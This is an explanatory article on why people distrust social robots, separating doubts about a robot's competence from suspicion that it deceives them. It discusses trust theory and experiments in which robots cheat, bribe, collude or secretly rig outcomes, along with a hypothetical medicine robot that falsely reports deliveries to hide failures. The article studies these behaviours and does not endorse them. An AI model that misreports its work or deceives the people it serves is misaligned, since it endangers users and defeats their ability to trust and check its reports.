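# Distrust of social robots: judging a robot incapable versus suspecting it of deception

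## Two reasons for not trusting a robot

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. People who live or work with one may be unwilling to rely on it for two different reasons. One is competence distrust, in which they judge the robot unable to do the task or unreliable at it. The other is suspicion of intent, in which they believe, without being sure, that the robot or the people behind it are deceiving them or working against them.

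Suppose a home robot brings an elderly woman her heart tablets at eight each morning. One day it reports that it has delivered them, but at noon she finds the box still in its tray. The robot may have misread its sensors and registered a release that never happened, or its maker may have set it up to hide failures by reporting a delivery every morning, whether or not it made one. The box in the tray fits both explanations equally well, but they call for different responses. If the cause was a sensor error, the robot needs a repair, and she should check the tray until then. Its other reports, such as that the front door is locked, rely on other sensors and may be as reliable as ever. If the maker set the robot up to hide failures, she has reason to doubt every reassuring message, especially those she can't check.

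### Trust and its grounds

A prominent account of trust comes from research on people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The truster expects the other party to do something particular that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. The truster must therefore have something to lose, in this case a dose of heart medicine. Trust is the willingness to take that risk, and actually taking it is a further step.

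Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from similar concepts, including cooperation and predictability. A control mechanism can produce cooperation without trust. If the woman counts her tablets every evening, she can go along with the robot while trusting it very little. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, which is why nobody brings that boss bad news. A robot that announces a delivery every morning regardless of the facts is predictable in the same way.

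On this account, whether someone is worth trusting depends on their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, since a person can be excellent at technical analysis and hopeless with customers. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other person wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, and one sign of it is a match between words and actions. A customer who rejects the principle of profit at all costs would not see integrity in a company that follows it faithfully.

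In the medicine case, a misread sensor counts only against the robot's ability. A concealed failure counts against its integrity, because what the robot announced doesn't match what it did. It also counts against the robot's benevolence if the concealment serves the maker at the woman's expense.

The three grounds can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with a potential mentor who knows the profession thoroughly and is honest with everyone, but has no particular attachment to the junior employee. The employee might still hesitate to confess a mistake. A well-meaning mentor who lacked that knowledge could harm the employee's career. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more later, as direct experience accumulates. They offered these propositions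 about people in organisations for others to test. If the pattern carries over to robots, a new owner would judge a robot's honesty largely by its reputation.

Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, so their account may not carry over to machines. Research on automation long left out benevolence and integrity. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes a literature in which automated systems have no motives, and users worry about reliability and ability but not about deception, betrayal or exploitation. That view was reasonable for a thermostat but fits less well with robots that hold conversations and act as partners. The review cites work by Ullman and colleagues that divides trust in robots into performance trust, which is confidence that a robot is reliable and capable,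 and moral trust, which is confidence that it is sincere and ethical. Ability belongs to performance trust and integrity to moral trust. Benevolence has no place of its own in this scheme, but confidence that a robot is well disposed towards its user fits best under moral trust. Performance trust alone may be enough for a robot in a factory job with no human contact, but a robot that deals closely with people needs moral trust as well.

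### Distrust and the absence of reliance

Many philosophers make a similar division, holding that trust is more than reliance. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this view with ordinary examples. People rely on a chair to hold them and may be disappointed if it gives way, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Annette Baier held that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on them to act out of goodwill and not from fear or by accident. Katherine Hawley, writing in 2014, attributed the difference to commitment. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, that person relies on the colleague but has no right to complain when there are none. Once the two regularly eat together and have discussed the next day's menu, a missed lunch starts to look like a let-down that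 calls for an apology.

On Hawley's account, to distrust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to doing it and yet not to rely on them to meet it. Non-reliance alone is not distrust. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* points out that nobody relies on a table to tell the time, or on friends to buy them champagne five days a week, but it would be strange to call either distrust. Hawley also describes two armed strangers who meet by chance in the lawless desert of the Wild West. Neither has undertaken to spare the other, so although each may predict what the other will do, they neither trust nor distrust each other.

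So a woman who never asks her robot vacuum cleaner to fetch her tablets does not distrust it. She can distrust the medicine robot, because its maker sold it for that job and it announces each morning that the job is done. Hawley understood commitment broadly and allowed that a role can confer one without an explicit promise. Whether a robot can have commitments of its own is less clear. Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which allows for trust in some machines without specifying which. Assigning the commitment to the robot's maker or operator instead raises other problems. Bennett (2023) notes in *Trusting groups* that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance holds there.

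Hawley's account of distrust also needs amending. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, imagines a shopper, Hilary, who knows that an online retailer has promised delivery by Christmas and fully expects it to keep the promise. Hilary still buys the present from a local shop, to support local business. Hawley's wording wrongly counts this as distrust, because Hilary recognises a commitment and does not rely on it. Tallant adds that, for distrust, the lack of reliance must come from reservations about whether the other party can be relied upon. Kelsall also builds on commitment but drops reliance from the account of trust altogether.

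Tallant's amendment matters a great deal for robots. The woman may ask a neighbour to bring her tablets because she enjoys the visit, so an observer who sees only that she has stopped using the robot cannot infer that she distrusts it, let alone why.

Even with the amendment, "reservations" covers both the faulty gripper and the dishonest announcement. Sitkin and Roth (1993) drew the missing distinction in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*. They argued that formal rules and contracts often fail to restore broken trust in organisations because trust has two dimensions, reliability at specific tasks and congruence of values, and legalistic measures address only the first. They illustrated the theory with organisations' responses to employees with HIV/AIDS. A single case can show that a theory makes sense of events, but not how general the pattern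 is.

Still, the same reasoning applies easily to the medicine robot. A service contract and a monthly inspection would be a sensible response to a sensor that misreads, but they would do little to reassure a woman who thinks the maker would rather have a clean record than an accurate one, particularly if the inspector works from the robot's own delivery log.

An older dispute is whether distrust is more than a lack of trust. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, describe the two positions. In one-dimensional models, a single scale runs from strong distrust to strong trust. In two-dimensional models, trust and distrust are related but distinct, and each runs from low to high. Both start low between strangers, who gain reasons for each as they deal with one another. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, had argued for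 the two-dimensional view because relationships have many facets and a person can trust and distrust the same partner at the same time.

But Schoorman, who co-developed the 1995 model, wrote with colleagues in 2007 that they could find no credible evidence that distrust is a separate concept from trust. In 2017, Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki were still discussing how to distinguish trust from distrust empirically in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, and they called for new research on distrust, especially at the level of whole organisations.

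The two-dimensional view is useful even if the dispute remains unsettled. A woman who unpacked her robot this morning and one who has just found the undelivered box are both unwilling to rely on the robot for their health. The first has no evidence either way, while the second has a specific reason for doubt, and a single "low trust" score would hide this difference. The second woman can also consistently trust the robot in some matters and distrust it in others. She may happily let it carry her shopping and still not believe its announcements.

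### What suspicion adds

Distrust can be a settled attitude, while suspicion is less settled. Researchers on automation had written little about suspicion before *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) brought together work from communication, psychology, marketing, neurology and several other fields. The paper defines suspicion as a simultaneous combination of uncertainty, a perception of malicious intent, and heightened thinking, such as working through alternative explanations for something that doesn't make sense. "State-level" refers to a passing condition in a particular situation, as opposed to a suspicious temperament. The definition was written with information technology in mind, and it covers suspicion of information that an outside agent generates or passes on electronically. A robot's spoken report of a delivery fits that description well.

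*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a later report for the US Air Force to which Bobko and Hirshfield contributed, explains the role of each part. Uncertainty matters because suspicious users have suspended judgement and go on collecting evidence before deciding whether to trust or distrust the technology. Calhoun and colleagues therefore expected a consistently bad system to arouse hardly more suspicion than a consistently good one, since in both cases the user knows what the system will do. On that reasoning, the owner of a robot that never delivers the tablets would soon stop using it, without becoming suspicious. A robot that fails one morning in ten, but announces success on all ten, leaves its owner much more uncertain.

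If the woman spends an hour asking herself whether the battery ran low or the tray jammed, she is troubleshooting. She becomes suspicious only when she considers that someone may be acting against her interests. This could be the robot's developer, the organisation that uses it or a hacker.

In one experiment in the Air Force report, 261 undergraduates chose routes for a simulated military convoy with advice from an automated system. The training warned every participant that enemy agents might have hacked the system, to make malicious intent a possibility. The experimenters evidently did not rely on bad advice alone to raise that suspicion.

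Suspicion in this sense requires heightened thinking. A woman may believe, as many people do, that companies lie about their products. But if she hears the morning announcement and goes back to her crossword, she is not suspicious of it, because she is not trying to work out what happened to the tablets. Because this thinking takes effort, Calhoun and colleagues predicted that people with a heavy mental load would be less suspicious. Preliminary results from another experiment in the same programme, with 370 participants, suggest that suspicion rises, levels off and then declines, as one would expect if it is tiring. If so, a user who has stopped being suspicious may just be too tired to keep it up, and her calm is poor evidence that she now thinks the robot honest.

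Uncertainty also marks the point at which suspicion ends. Calhoun and colleagues contrast it with paranoia, in which a person has already decided, irrationally, that someone intends harm. They give the case of a computer that starts to run slowly. A suspicious user worries that someone may be trying to hack into it and tries to think of other reasons for the slowdown, while a paranoid one is certain that something is very wrong and shuts the machine down at once. (The example comes from a questionnaire they built to measure the trait.)

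Certainty need not be irrational, though. Suppose a technician shows the woman the line of code that announces a delivery at eight o'clock regardless of what the gripper has done. She now knows that the maker deceived her. She is no longer just suspicious, because she has good reason to distrust the robot's reports and no reason to keep puzzling over them. In practice, a suspicious person is still looking for evidence and can use it in either direction, while someone who has reached a verdict, rightly or wrongly, has largely stopped looking.

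The verdict may in turn lead to later suspicions. Bobko and colleagues concluded from their review that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it, though they were proposing a model for others to test. Having caught one false announcement in her kitchen, for example, the woman might start to wonder about the message that the front door is locked.

A user can hold both kinds of distrust at once. She may think the gripper clumsy and also suspect that someone has arranged to keep this from her. In the medicine example, suspecting concealment means also doubting the robot's ability, because a robot set up to hide failures must have failures to hide. But she can think the robot clumsy without doubting anyone's honesty, or suspect a capable robot of holding back her tablets on somebody's instructions. If she holds both views, a new gripper will address only her doubt about the robot's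 ability.

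## What makes a robot's mistake look deliberate

The woman who finds her tablets still in the tray has to explain something she did not see happen. Psychologists call a person's explanation for an act an attribution, and it affects how the person reacts. Someone who thinks a bump in the street was an accident will react very differently from someone who thinks it was a deliberate shove. According to *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, people largely agree on which human acts are intentional, but their skill at judging humans may not carry over to robots.

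People can mistake a robot's intended behaviour for a fault. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) analyses 39 encounters between people and a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory. The participants experienced 43 real errors, such as a failure to grab a coffee capsule. Some of them also counted three intended behaviours as errors. The robot gripped cups tightly to hold them reliably, took two at a time so that a full one would not be too hot, and pulled hard on the capsule dispenser.

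A malfunction does not rule out an intention. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, researchers made 34 picture stories about a humanoid robot, iCub, and had people move a slider to show whether its behaviour had a mechanical cause, such as a malfunction, or a mental one. The slider meant that favouring one explanation counted against the other, but people can
 combine the two. In *Helping or watching it happen*, a robot failed to pick up its ball in a turn-taking game and reached towards a space on the board with an empty hand. The woman playing against it then placed her own ball where it would have stopped the robot from winning, had its move succeeded. She seems to have inferred a plan from the failed move. People therefore have to judge whether the mistake itself was part of a plan, not just whether the robot has intentions.

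To judge whether a robot's mistake was deliberate, a person can consider who gains from it, when it happens, whether it repeats and what the robot does afterwards. Experimenters have varied these cues mostly in games, where the rules define what a wrong move is and who benefits from it. The robots in these games "cheat" only in the sense that a program or a hidden operator makes them break the rules.

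### Cheating at rock-paper-scissors

*No Fair!!*, a 2010 experiment by Short, Hart and colleagues, began this line of work. People played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot that one of the researchers secretly operated (the Wizard of Oz method). Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three versions of the game, each played by a different group. In the first, Nico played fairly. In the second, it announced three times that it had won a round it had lost or tied. In the third, it made the same false announcements and also changed its hand to the winning sign.

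When the robot only made the announcements, players thought it was malfunctioning. When it also changed its hand, they thought it was cheating, became more engaged and attributed more agency to it, meaning they treated it as something that acts on purpose. Short and colleagues measured agency by the number of words players spoke to the robot, according to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020). This measure is indirect, because people also talk to machines they don't think act on purpose, such as a vending machine that has kept their money.

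Both kinds of cheating gave Nico the same undeserved wins, so Nico's gain cannot explain why players judged them differently. A more likely reason is that one is harder to do by accident. A single fault in the robot's vision or speech could make it announce the wrong winner. To turn a losing hand into a winning one, the robot has to register the loss, select the winning sign and form it in time, and few faults would produce that sequence by chance.

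The medicine robot's morning announcement is much more like Nico's false claims than like Nico's change of hand. If people judge the announcement as they judged those claims, most owners would blame a false delivery report on a malfunction, even if the robot's maker had planned it.

In *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans* (2015), Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues kept the change of hand but varied who benefited from it. Their robot cheated to win, to lose, to tie a round it was winning or to tie a round it was losing. As Yasuda and colleagues report, players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, both at the time and after the game. Every version involved an illegal change of hand, so the movement alone could not have produced the difference. Cheating to lose takes as much skill as cheating to win, but players would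 not expect an opponent to want to lose.

Some definitions of cheating depend on who gains. *Validity of an Instrument to Detect Cheating* defines it as the deliberate violation of a social norm to obtain a personal benefit. A robot that deliberately loses a round breaks the rules but does not cheat under this definition, because it does not act for its own benefit.

### The cheating detector and its rivals

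Litoiu and colleagues took their result as evidence that humans have a "cheating detector". On this hypothesis, people evolved to spot cheats as a guard against exploitation, and the same mechanism makes them quick to see agency in anything that cheats, even a machine.

The idea comes from research on reasoning, especially a puzzle called the Wason card selection task. People see four cards and a rule, such as "if the letter on one side is a vowel, the number on the other must be even", and choose which cards to turn over to check it. About 6% get the answer right when the rule is arbitrary, like this one, compared with about 80% when it resembles a social contract, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18". *Reason and less* recounts some evolutionary psychologists' explanation that the second kind of rule triggers a mental module for catching cheats.

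According to *Adaptive Memory*, the mechanism for detecting cheaters appears to be highly sensitive to intentional cheating and less sensitive to accidental cheating. If so, it needs information about intention before it can respond, and it is unclear where people get that information when the suspect is a robot. The mechanism therefore does not obviously explain why a robot's mistake looks deliberate.

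Other researchers doubt that any such module exists. *Trustworthy Tricksters* cites memory experiments in which people remembered cheats well where cooperation was the norm, but remembered trustworthy partners particularly well where hardly anyone cooperated. This suggests a general response to broken expectations. However, surprise alone does not explain the robot results very well. A robot that cheats to lose is surely at least as surprising as one that cheats to win, but players saw less agency in it.

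Negativity bias is a more serious rival explanation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) reports that people more often believed they were playing against a human, rather than a computer, when the offer was unusually bad than when it was unusually good. This held even when the human partners had no financial stake in the game. In further experiments, people who lost a gamble were more likely to suspect that an impartial participant had influenced it. On this account, people suspect an agent because they lost, whether or not anyone profited. In rock-paper-scissors, the robot gains when the player loses, so the comparison by Litoiu and colleagues does not show whether people are detecting cheating or tend to attribute bad outcomes to an agent.

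An experiment with spectators helps a little, because they had no stake in the game. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people online two videos of Battleship, a game in which players try to sink ships they cannot see. Each group watched either a man or a small humanoid robot play. The player followed the rules in the honest video, but in the dishonest one moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. The same player won in both videos. After exclusions, 179 of the 200 recruits remained. Their average ratings on seven-point scales were as follows:

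| Rating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating | Human, honest | Human, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.63 | 2.36 | 5.38 | 1.88 |
| Intelligence | 4.95 | 5.22 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Intentionality | 4.91 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.81 |

The trustworthiness score combined ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, so it roughly measures moral trust. Cheating lowered the robot's score by more than three points, while its intelligence rating rose slightly. People can evidently lose trust in a robot's honesty without thinking less of its abilities.

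Cheating also raised the ratings of intentionality, although the spectators had lost nothing. Ullman and colleagues relate this to the side-effect effect, the philosopher Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. If disapproval affects judgements of intention in this way, an owner angry about a missed dose may see more purpose in it than the facts support. The rise was smaller for the robot than for the human, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = .09). The researchers also acknowledge that the question may have confused people. An honest player also places pieces on purpose, which could explain why even the honest videos scored around 5.

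Yasuda and colleagues tested another rival explanation, that cheating stands out because it breaks a social norm. People tend to blame a character trait such as laziness when someone drops an empty container on the pavement, whereas someone who puts it in a bin may just be doing what people normally do with rubbish. If that reasoning extends to robots, other kinds of bad behaviour should also make a robot look like an agent.

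Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao robot controlled by a hidden operator. Twice between rounds 11 and 20, after losing, the robot changed its hand and declared itself the winner with one group, swore while conceding the round with another, and with a third conceded and told the player "you still suck at this game". With the control group, it said only that it needed to stretch its hand.

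Swearing, insults and cheating all drew far more emotion than the stretch. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating drew more anger, confusion and surprise. Players also spoke to the robot much more when it cheated. On average, they spoke 35% of their words in the two cheating rounds, compared with 15% in the insult rounds, 10% in the swearing rounds and 7% in the stretch rounds. The difference between cheating and insults was not quite statistically significant (p = .061).

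After the game, coders who did not know which robot each player had met read the players' written descriptions. They found significantly more talk of agency, and of beliefs, intentions and desires, after cheating than after the stretch, which was the control. Yasuda and colleagues conclude that there is something particular about cheating. Their data support this only in part, because cheating did not differ significantly from swearing or insults on agency. Cheating differed reliably from the control and the other two did not, but that is weak evidence that cheating differs from them. The ratings of honesty and fairness are clearer, because players scored the cheating robot below every other robot on both.

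Even a clear difference would have had more than one explanation, because only the cheating robot took anything from the player. When the robot swore or insulted the player, it still conceded the round, so negativity bias would predict the same pattern as a cheating detector. Repetition may also have mattered, because an error that adapts to circumstances looks more like the work of a mind than one that is identical each time. The robot used the same curse or insult both times, which Yasuda and colleagues suspect may have made it "seem more robotic", whereas each cheat depended on the player's hand.

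In *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception*, Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had a robot break several norms during a competitive scavenger hunt, including by cheating and making loud noises. People who met the robot differed from a control group in trust, enjoyment and discomfort, but the comparison does not separate the effect of cheating from that of the other violations.

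### Errors in the person's favour

If people suspected intent only when they lost, they should assume that a robot that cheats in their favour is broken. *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck, 2016) describes an experiment with such a robot. Sixty people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao and earned 50 cents for each win. For half of them, the robot changed its hand about once every four rounds in order to lose, which raised their earnings by 20 to 25%. Later the robot asked, as a favour, for descriptions of a long series of icons, a task the researchers had designed to be boring.

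Three of the 30 participants who met the bribing robot reported the bribe in an interview, as a malfunction. The abstract gives the figure as three of sixty, which includes the 30 participants who never met that robot. The other 27 who did meet it did not necessarily see an intention, because they may have noticed nothing or preferred to say nothing. Sandoval and colleagues point out that players had a reason to keep quiet, since they wanted to keep the money.

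Participants said more in the written questionnaire, where 11 of the 30 mentioned the odd behaviour (the abstract gives 10%, which doesn't match the results). None of them condemned it. Five were confused, two saw it as kindness, two were disappointed and two felt they should return the help. One wrote "I don't understand why the robot cheats to let me win", and another thought the changes of hand made the robot "seem more conscious". At least some players, then, thought the robot was losing on purpose but did not suspect it of working against them, since deliberate behaviour becomes suspicious only when a person can imagine a hostile reason for it.

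The players rated the bribing robot as slightly more likeable than the honest one, but they later described fewer icons for it, 5.5 on average against 10.1. Nearly all of that gap came from the versions in which the robot said "I need your help later" during the game. With that line, the bribing robot got fewer than four descriptions and the honest one about 13. With the vaguer "Enjoy the extra money", both got about seven. Perhaps combining a gift with an open request made it too obvious that the gift was meant to secure the favour. But none of the players connected the extra wins with the favour in their comments, so this is a guess.

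People can become suspicious of generosity when they see no motive for it. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people turn down free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. The better they found the robot's explanation for its offer, the less they suspected hidden reasons (r = −.376). The same held for offers from a human (r = −.557). These are correlations, and people who already trusted the robot may have been easier to satisfy with an explanation. Still, they fit the idea that when a benefit is unexplained, people look for whoever stands to gain from it.

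A robot with nothing to gain may escape such scrutiny. *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* describes a robot that declared the winner of each round but did not compete. Its designers had it secretly even out the players' winnings, hoping people would play longer, and relied on the belief that robots perceive things better than humans do. Some players approved of the scheme when they learned of it afterwards, and others lost interest because they thought it was unfair. The robot did deceive the players, but it showed none of the cues that made Nico's change of hand look like cheating.

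### Two lamps and a losing bet

In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people gamble for chocolate coins alongside two robots that looked like desk lamps and had no face or voice. The participants played a computerised version of Find the Lady, in which a player picks one card out of three after a shuffle. One robot, the Dealer, appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. The other, the Advisor, recommended a card by pressing one of three buttons with a small plastic arm. A researcher in another room operated both robots.

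The Advisor was right in each of the first nine rounds. The tenth round was double or nothing. In the control condition, the Advisor was right again and all 24 players kept their winnings. In the Collusion condition, it was wrong and the other 24 players lost everything. The two robots then turned towards each other and bobbed up and down together, as they had done to celebrate wins.

The researchers did not ask directly about collusion, so that people remained free to call the last tip a mistake. In open-ended interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 people in the Collusion condition brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen described a joint effort to deceive them, and two described a simple mistake. One said, "It was their plan all along." Another said, "I trusted him. I listened to him." Nobody in the control condition mentioned intentions, but nothing had happened there that needed explaining.

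The experience also seemed to affect people's attitudes to robots in general. On a standard questionnaire, the Collusion group reported more negative attitudes on all three scales, which cover interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and emotions in dealing with them. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 people in that group who spoke about robots in general were negative, compared with one of 22 in the control group. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the loss and note that the effect may have been temporary.

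Some of the other results are weaker than the paper suggests. Participants arranged circles on a screen to show how close they felt the robots were to each other and to themselves. The Collusion group put the two robots closer together, which the researchers read as support for perceived collaboration. They report p = .05 both for this difference (t(46) = 1.9) and for a lower rating of the Advisor's warmth (t(46) = 1.8). In a two-tailed test, these values correspond to p-values of roughly .06 and .08, so neither difference is significant at the 5% level, which requires a t of about 2.01. The main evidence for the findings comes from the interviews and the attitude scales (t = 3.7, 3.6 and 2.1).

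Three things changed together in the last round: the advice was wrong, the player lost everything and the robots celebrated. Heimann Saadon and colleagues say participants inferred a plan largely because of the robots' gestures, and one participant complained, "They were celebrating together, that I lost." But no group received the wrong advice without the celebration, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have inferred a plan from the advice alone.

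The celebration was a strong cue. In the researchers' script, when a player ignored the Advisor's tip and lost, the Advisor drooped as if disappointed. Only one participant in each condition tested the advice, though, so hardly anyone can have seen this. For nearly everyone in the Collusion group, the Advisor's first reaction to their losing was to celebrate with their opponent. Testing a group that received the same bad tip and then saw the Advisor droop would show how much of the suspicion came from the celebration.

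Losing may also have contributed. In *Robots Playing Fair?*, Biswas and Murray (2025) had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot, Pepper, or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Players trusted Pepper more than Alexa, and Pepper's visible actions strengthened their sense of fairness, but winning or losing made no significant difference to trust. This counts against the idea that any lost game breeds distrust, but an ordinary defeat is much milder than losing all one's winnings on a trusted partner's advice.

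The choice of game could also have primed people to suspect a con. Find the Lady, or three-card monte, is a street con in which the dealer often works with an accomplice who pretends to be on the victim's side. Anyone who knew this could easily have taken the friendly advisor for such an accomplice, because its one bad tip came when everything was at stake.

The Collusion group also rated the Advisor as less competent (t = 2.23, p = .02), whereas spectators in the Battleship experiment had thought a cheating robot slightly cleverer. The researchers suggest that the feeling of betrayal outweighed any admiration. But some people may have marked the Advisor down because its last tip was wrong. People could therefore give a robot a low competence score while firmly believing that it had cheated, and a designer who saw only that score might try to improve the robot's accuracy.

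### How much one bad tip should count

Whether those 16 people reasoned well is a separate question from why they reasoned as they did. (In one respect they were right, since someone had indeed planned their loss, although the planners were the experimenters.) Probability theory gives a standard for how far evidence should move a person between two explanations:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

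The prior odds are how plausible trickery seemed, relative to honest error, before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there was a trick, divided by its probability if there was not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds a person should hold after seeing the evidence.

Suppose an honest advisor gets one tip in ten wrong, at random. The probability of nine correct tips followed by a wrong one is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Suppose also that a robot planning a trick would be certain to produce this exact pattern, building trust with correct tips and then giving a wrong one when the stakes were highest. The likelihood ratio in favor of trickery is 1 ÷ 0.039, or about 26. Someone who initially thought trickery had a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) should now put it at about 21% (odds of about 26 to 99). Someone who started at 5% should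 now be at about 58%.

These numbers are only illustrative. At 21%, a player should still think a mistake much more likely. But a player who knows Find the Lady as a con might start well above 5%, so two people can watch the same game, reason equally well and disagree about whether the robot cheated.

The evidence is strong mainly because of the error's timing. If a trickster were equally likely to strike in any of the ten rounds, the probability of this pattern under trickery would fall from 1 to 0.1. The likelihood ratio would drop to 2.6, and a 1% suspicion would rise only to about 2.5%. An error at an important moment is also weaker evidence of intent if that moment was difficult. If a trickster were certain to strike in the final round, but the shuffle was unusually fast and an honest advisor would get it wrong half the time, the ratio would be about 5, and the same 1% suspicion would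 rise to only 5%.

The assumed 10% error rate, if anything, favors the robot, because no other fixed rate makes a single error at the end of ten tips more probable. If an honest advisor were wrong only one time in a hundred, the likelihood ratio would be about 109, and a 1% prior probability of deception would rise to about 53%. A very reliable robot's rare failures therefore look more suspicious than a less reliable robot's when they come at a bad time.

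The same rule applies to what the robot does next. If a joint celebration is five times as likely after a planned trick as after an honest mistake, a player who put the chance of a trick at 21% should raise it to about 57%. The factor of five is invented, since nobody has measured it, but it shows how the gesture could have led people to suspect a trick when they would otherwise have blamed the bad tip on error. The gesture would be much weaker evidence if players knew that the robots bobbed at the end of every game.

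Repeated errors in a robot's own favour can be a sign of cheating or of a fault. If a faulty robot misjudges rounds in both directions equally often, three errors in a row will all favour it with a probability of one in eight. That pattern is therefore eight times as likely from a robot that always cheats for itself. But a jammed sensor may produce the same error every time, in which case three identical errors would not distinguish the fault from deliberate cheating.

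Similarly, the woman with the medicine robot should be about as suspicious at noon as she was at breakfast, because the box in the tray is about as likely after a sensor error as after a concealed failure (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

She can learn more by setting up a case in which the explanations predict different results. Suppose she holds the box down on three mornings so that the robot cannot take it. If its sensor misses one failed delivery in ten, independently each time, the probability that it announces success on all three mornings is one in a thousand. A robot programmed to hide failures would announce success every time, as would one whose sensor had permanently stopped working. Three false announcements would therefore almost rule out an occasional glitch, but someone would have to look inside the robot to tell a dead sensor from a program that hides failures.

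## Why errors by expressive robots are taken personally

Suppose the medicine robot comes in two versions. One is a plain box on wheels that announces the morning delivery in a flat voice. The other turns its head to the woman, meets her eye and nods as it speaks. The nod may affect how she explains finding the tablets in the tray at noon, even though it is no evidence of what happened to them. People read each other's gaze, gestures and nods as signs of attention and intention, and a robot that shows these signs may seem more capable of failing on purpose.

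A robot can seem deliberate even without expressive cues. Zerka (2023) studied the intentionality bias, the tendency to take an ambiguous act as intended. When an accident could be read either way, the bias was at least as strong for robots as for humans. Zerka suggests that people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. If so, they may assume that someone meant the robot to do whatever it does, and they would suspect a plain robot as easily as an expressive one.

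Other evidence suggests that human-likeness matters. In *Exploring the Influence of Human-Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi cite a brain-imaging study in which activity in regions involved in thinking about other minds rose steadily as the robots became more humanlike. In another of their examples, people attributed an obviously mechanical malfunction to the robot's design, but kept explaining its behaviour in mental terms after a more humanlike slip. But they noted in 2025 that nobody had yet compared a humanlike robot with a mechanical-looking one making the same error. An experiment published the next year came close by varying how expressive a robot was while keeping its body the same.

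### Pepper with and without gestures

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied 50 men who each talked face to face with a Pepper robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. A hidden operator controlled Pepper from a script. With half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured as it spoke, and nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. With the other half, it followed the same script but stayed motionless and gave none of these signals.

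Each session lasted about two and a half hours and contained three interactions. Each interaction began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel, music or superpowers. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking.

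In the first two interactions, Pepper kept to the subject and its arguments made sense. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically, interrupted the man and asked him to repeat himself.

The researchers used a forehead sensor to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain, a sign of how active each area is. They also measured oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, in saliva samples taken at three points. The men filled in questionnaires about trust and rapport after each interaction, and the researchers counted from video how often a man changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

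Reported trust dropped sharply for both versions of the robot, and Pepper's influence over the men's choices fell by more than half. Some of the drop in influence would have happened without any loss of trust, because even a man who trusted Pepper as much as before should have followed fewer of its suggestions when its arguments were illogical.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it declined faster and more dramatically. Drexel University stresses that trust dropped sharply for both robots, and that only the loss of trust in the expressive one affected what people did. The researchers' own article, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors damaged trust and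 influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains responded to the errors. The men rated their trust only once after the errors began, so the ratings can't show how fast it fell. The biological measurements provide the strongest evidence of a difference between the robots.

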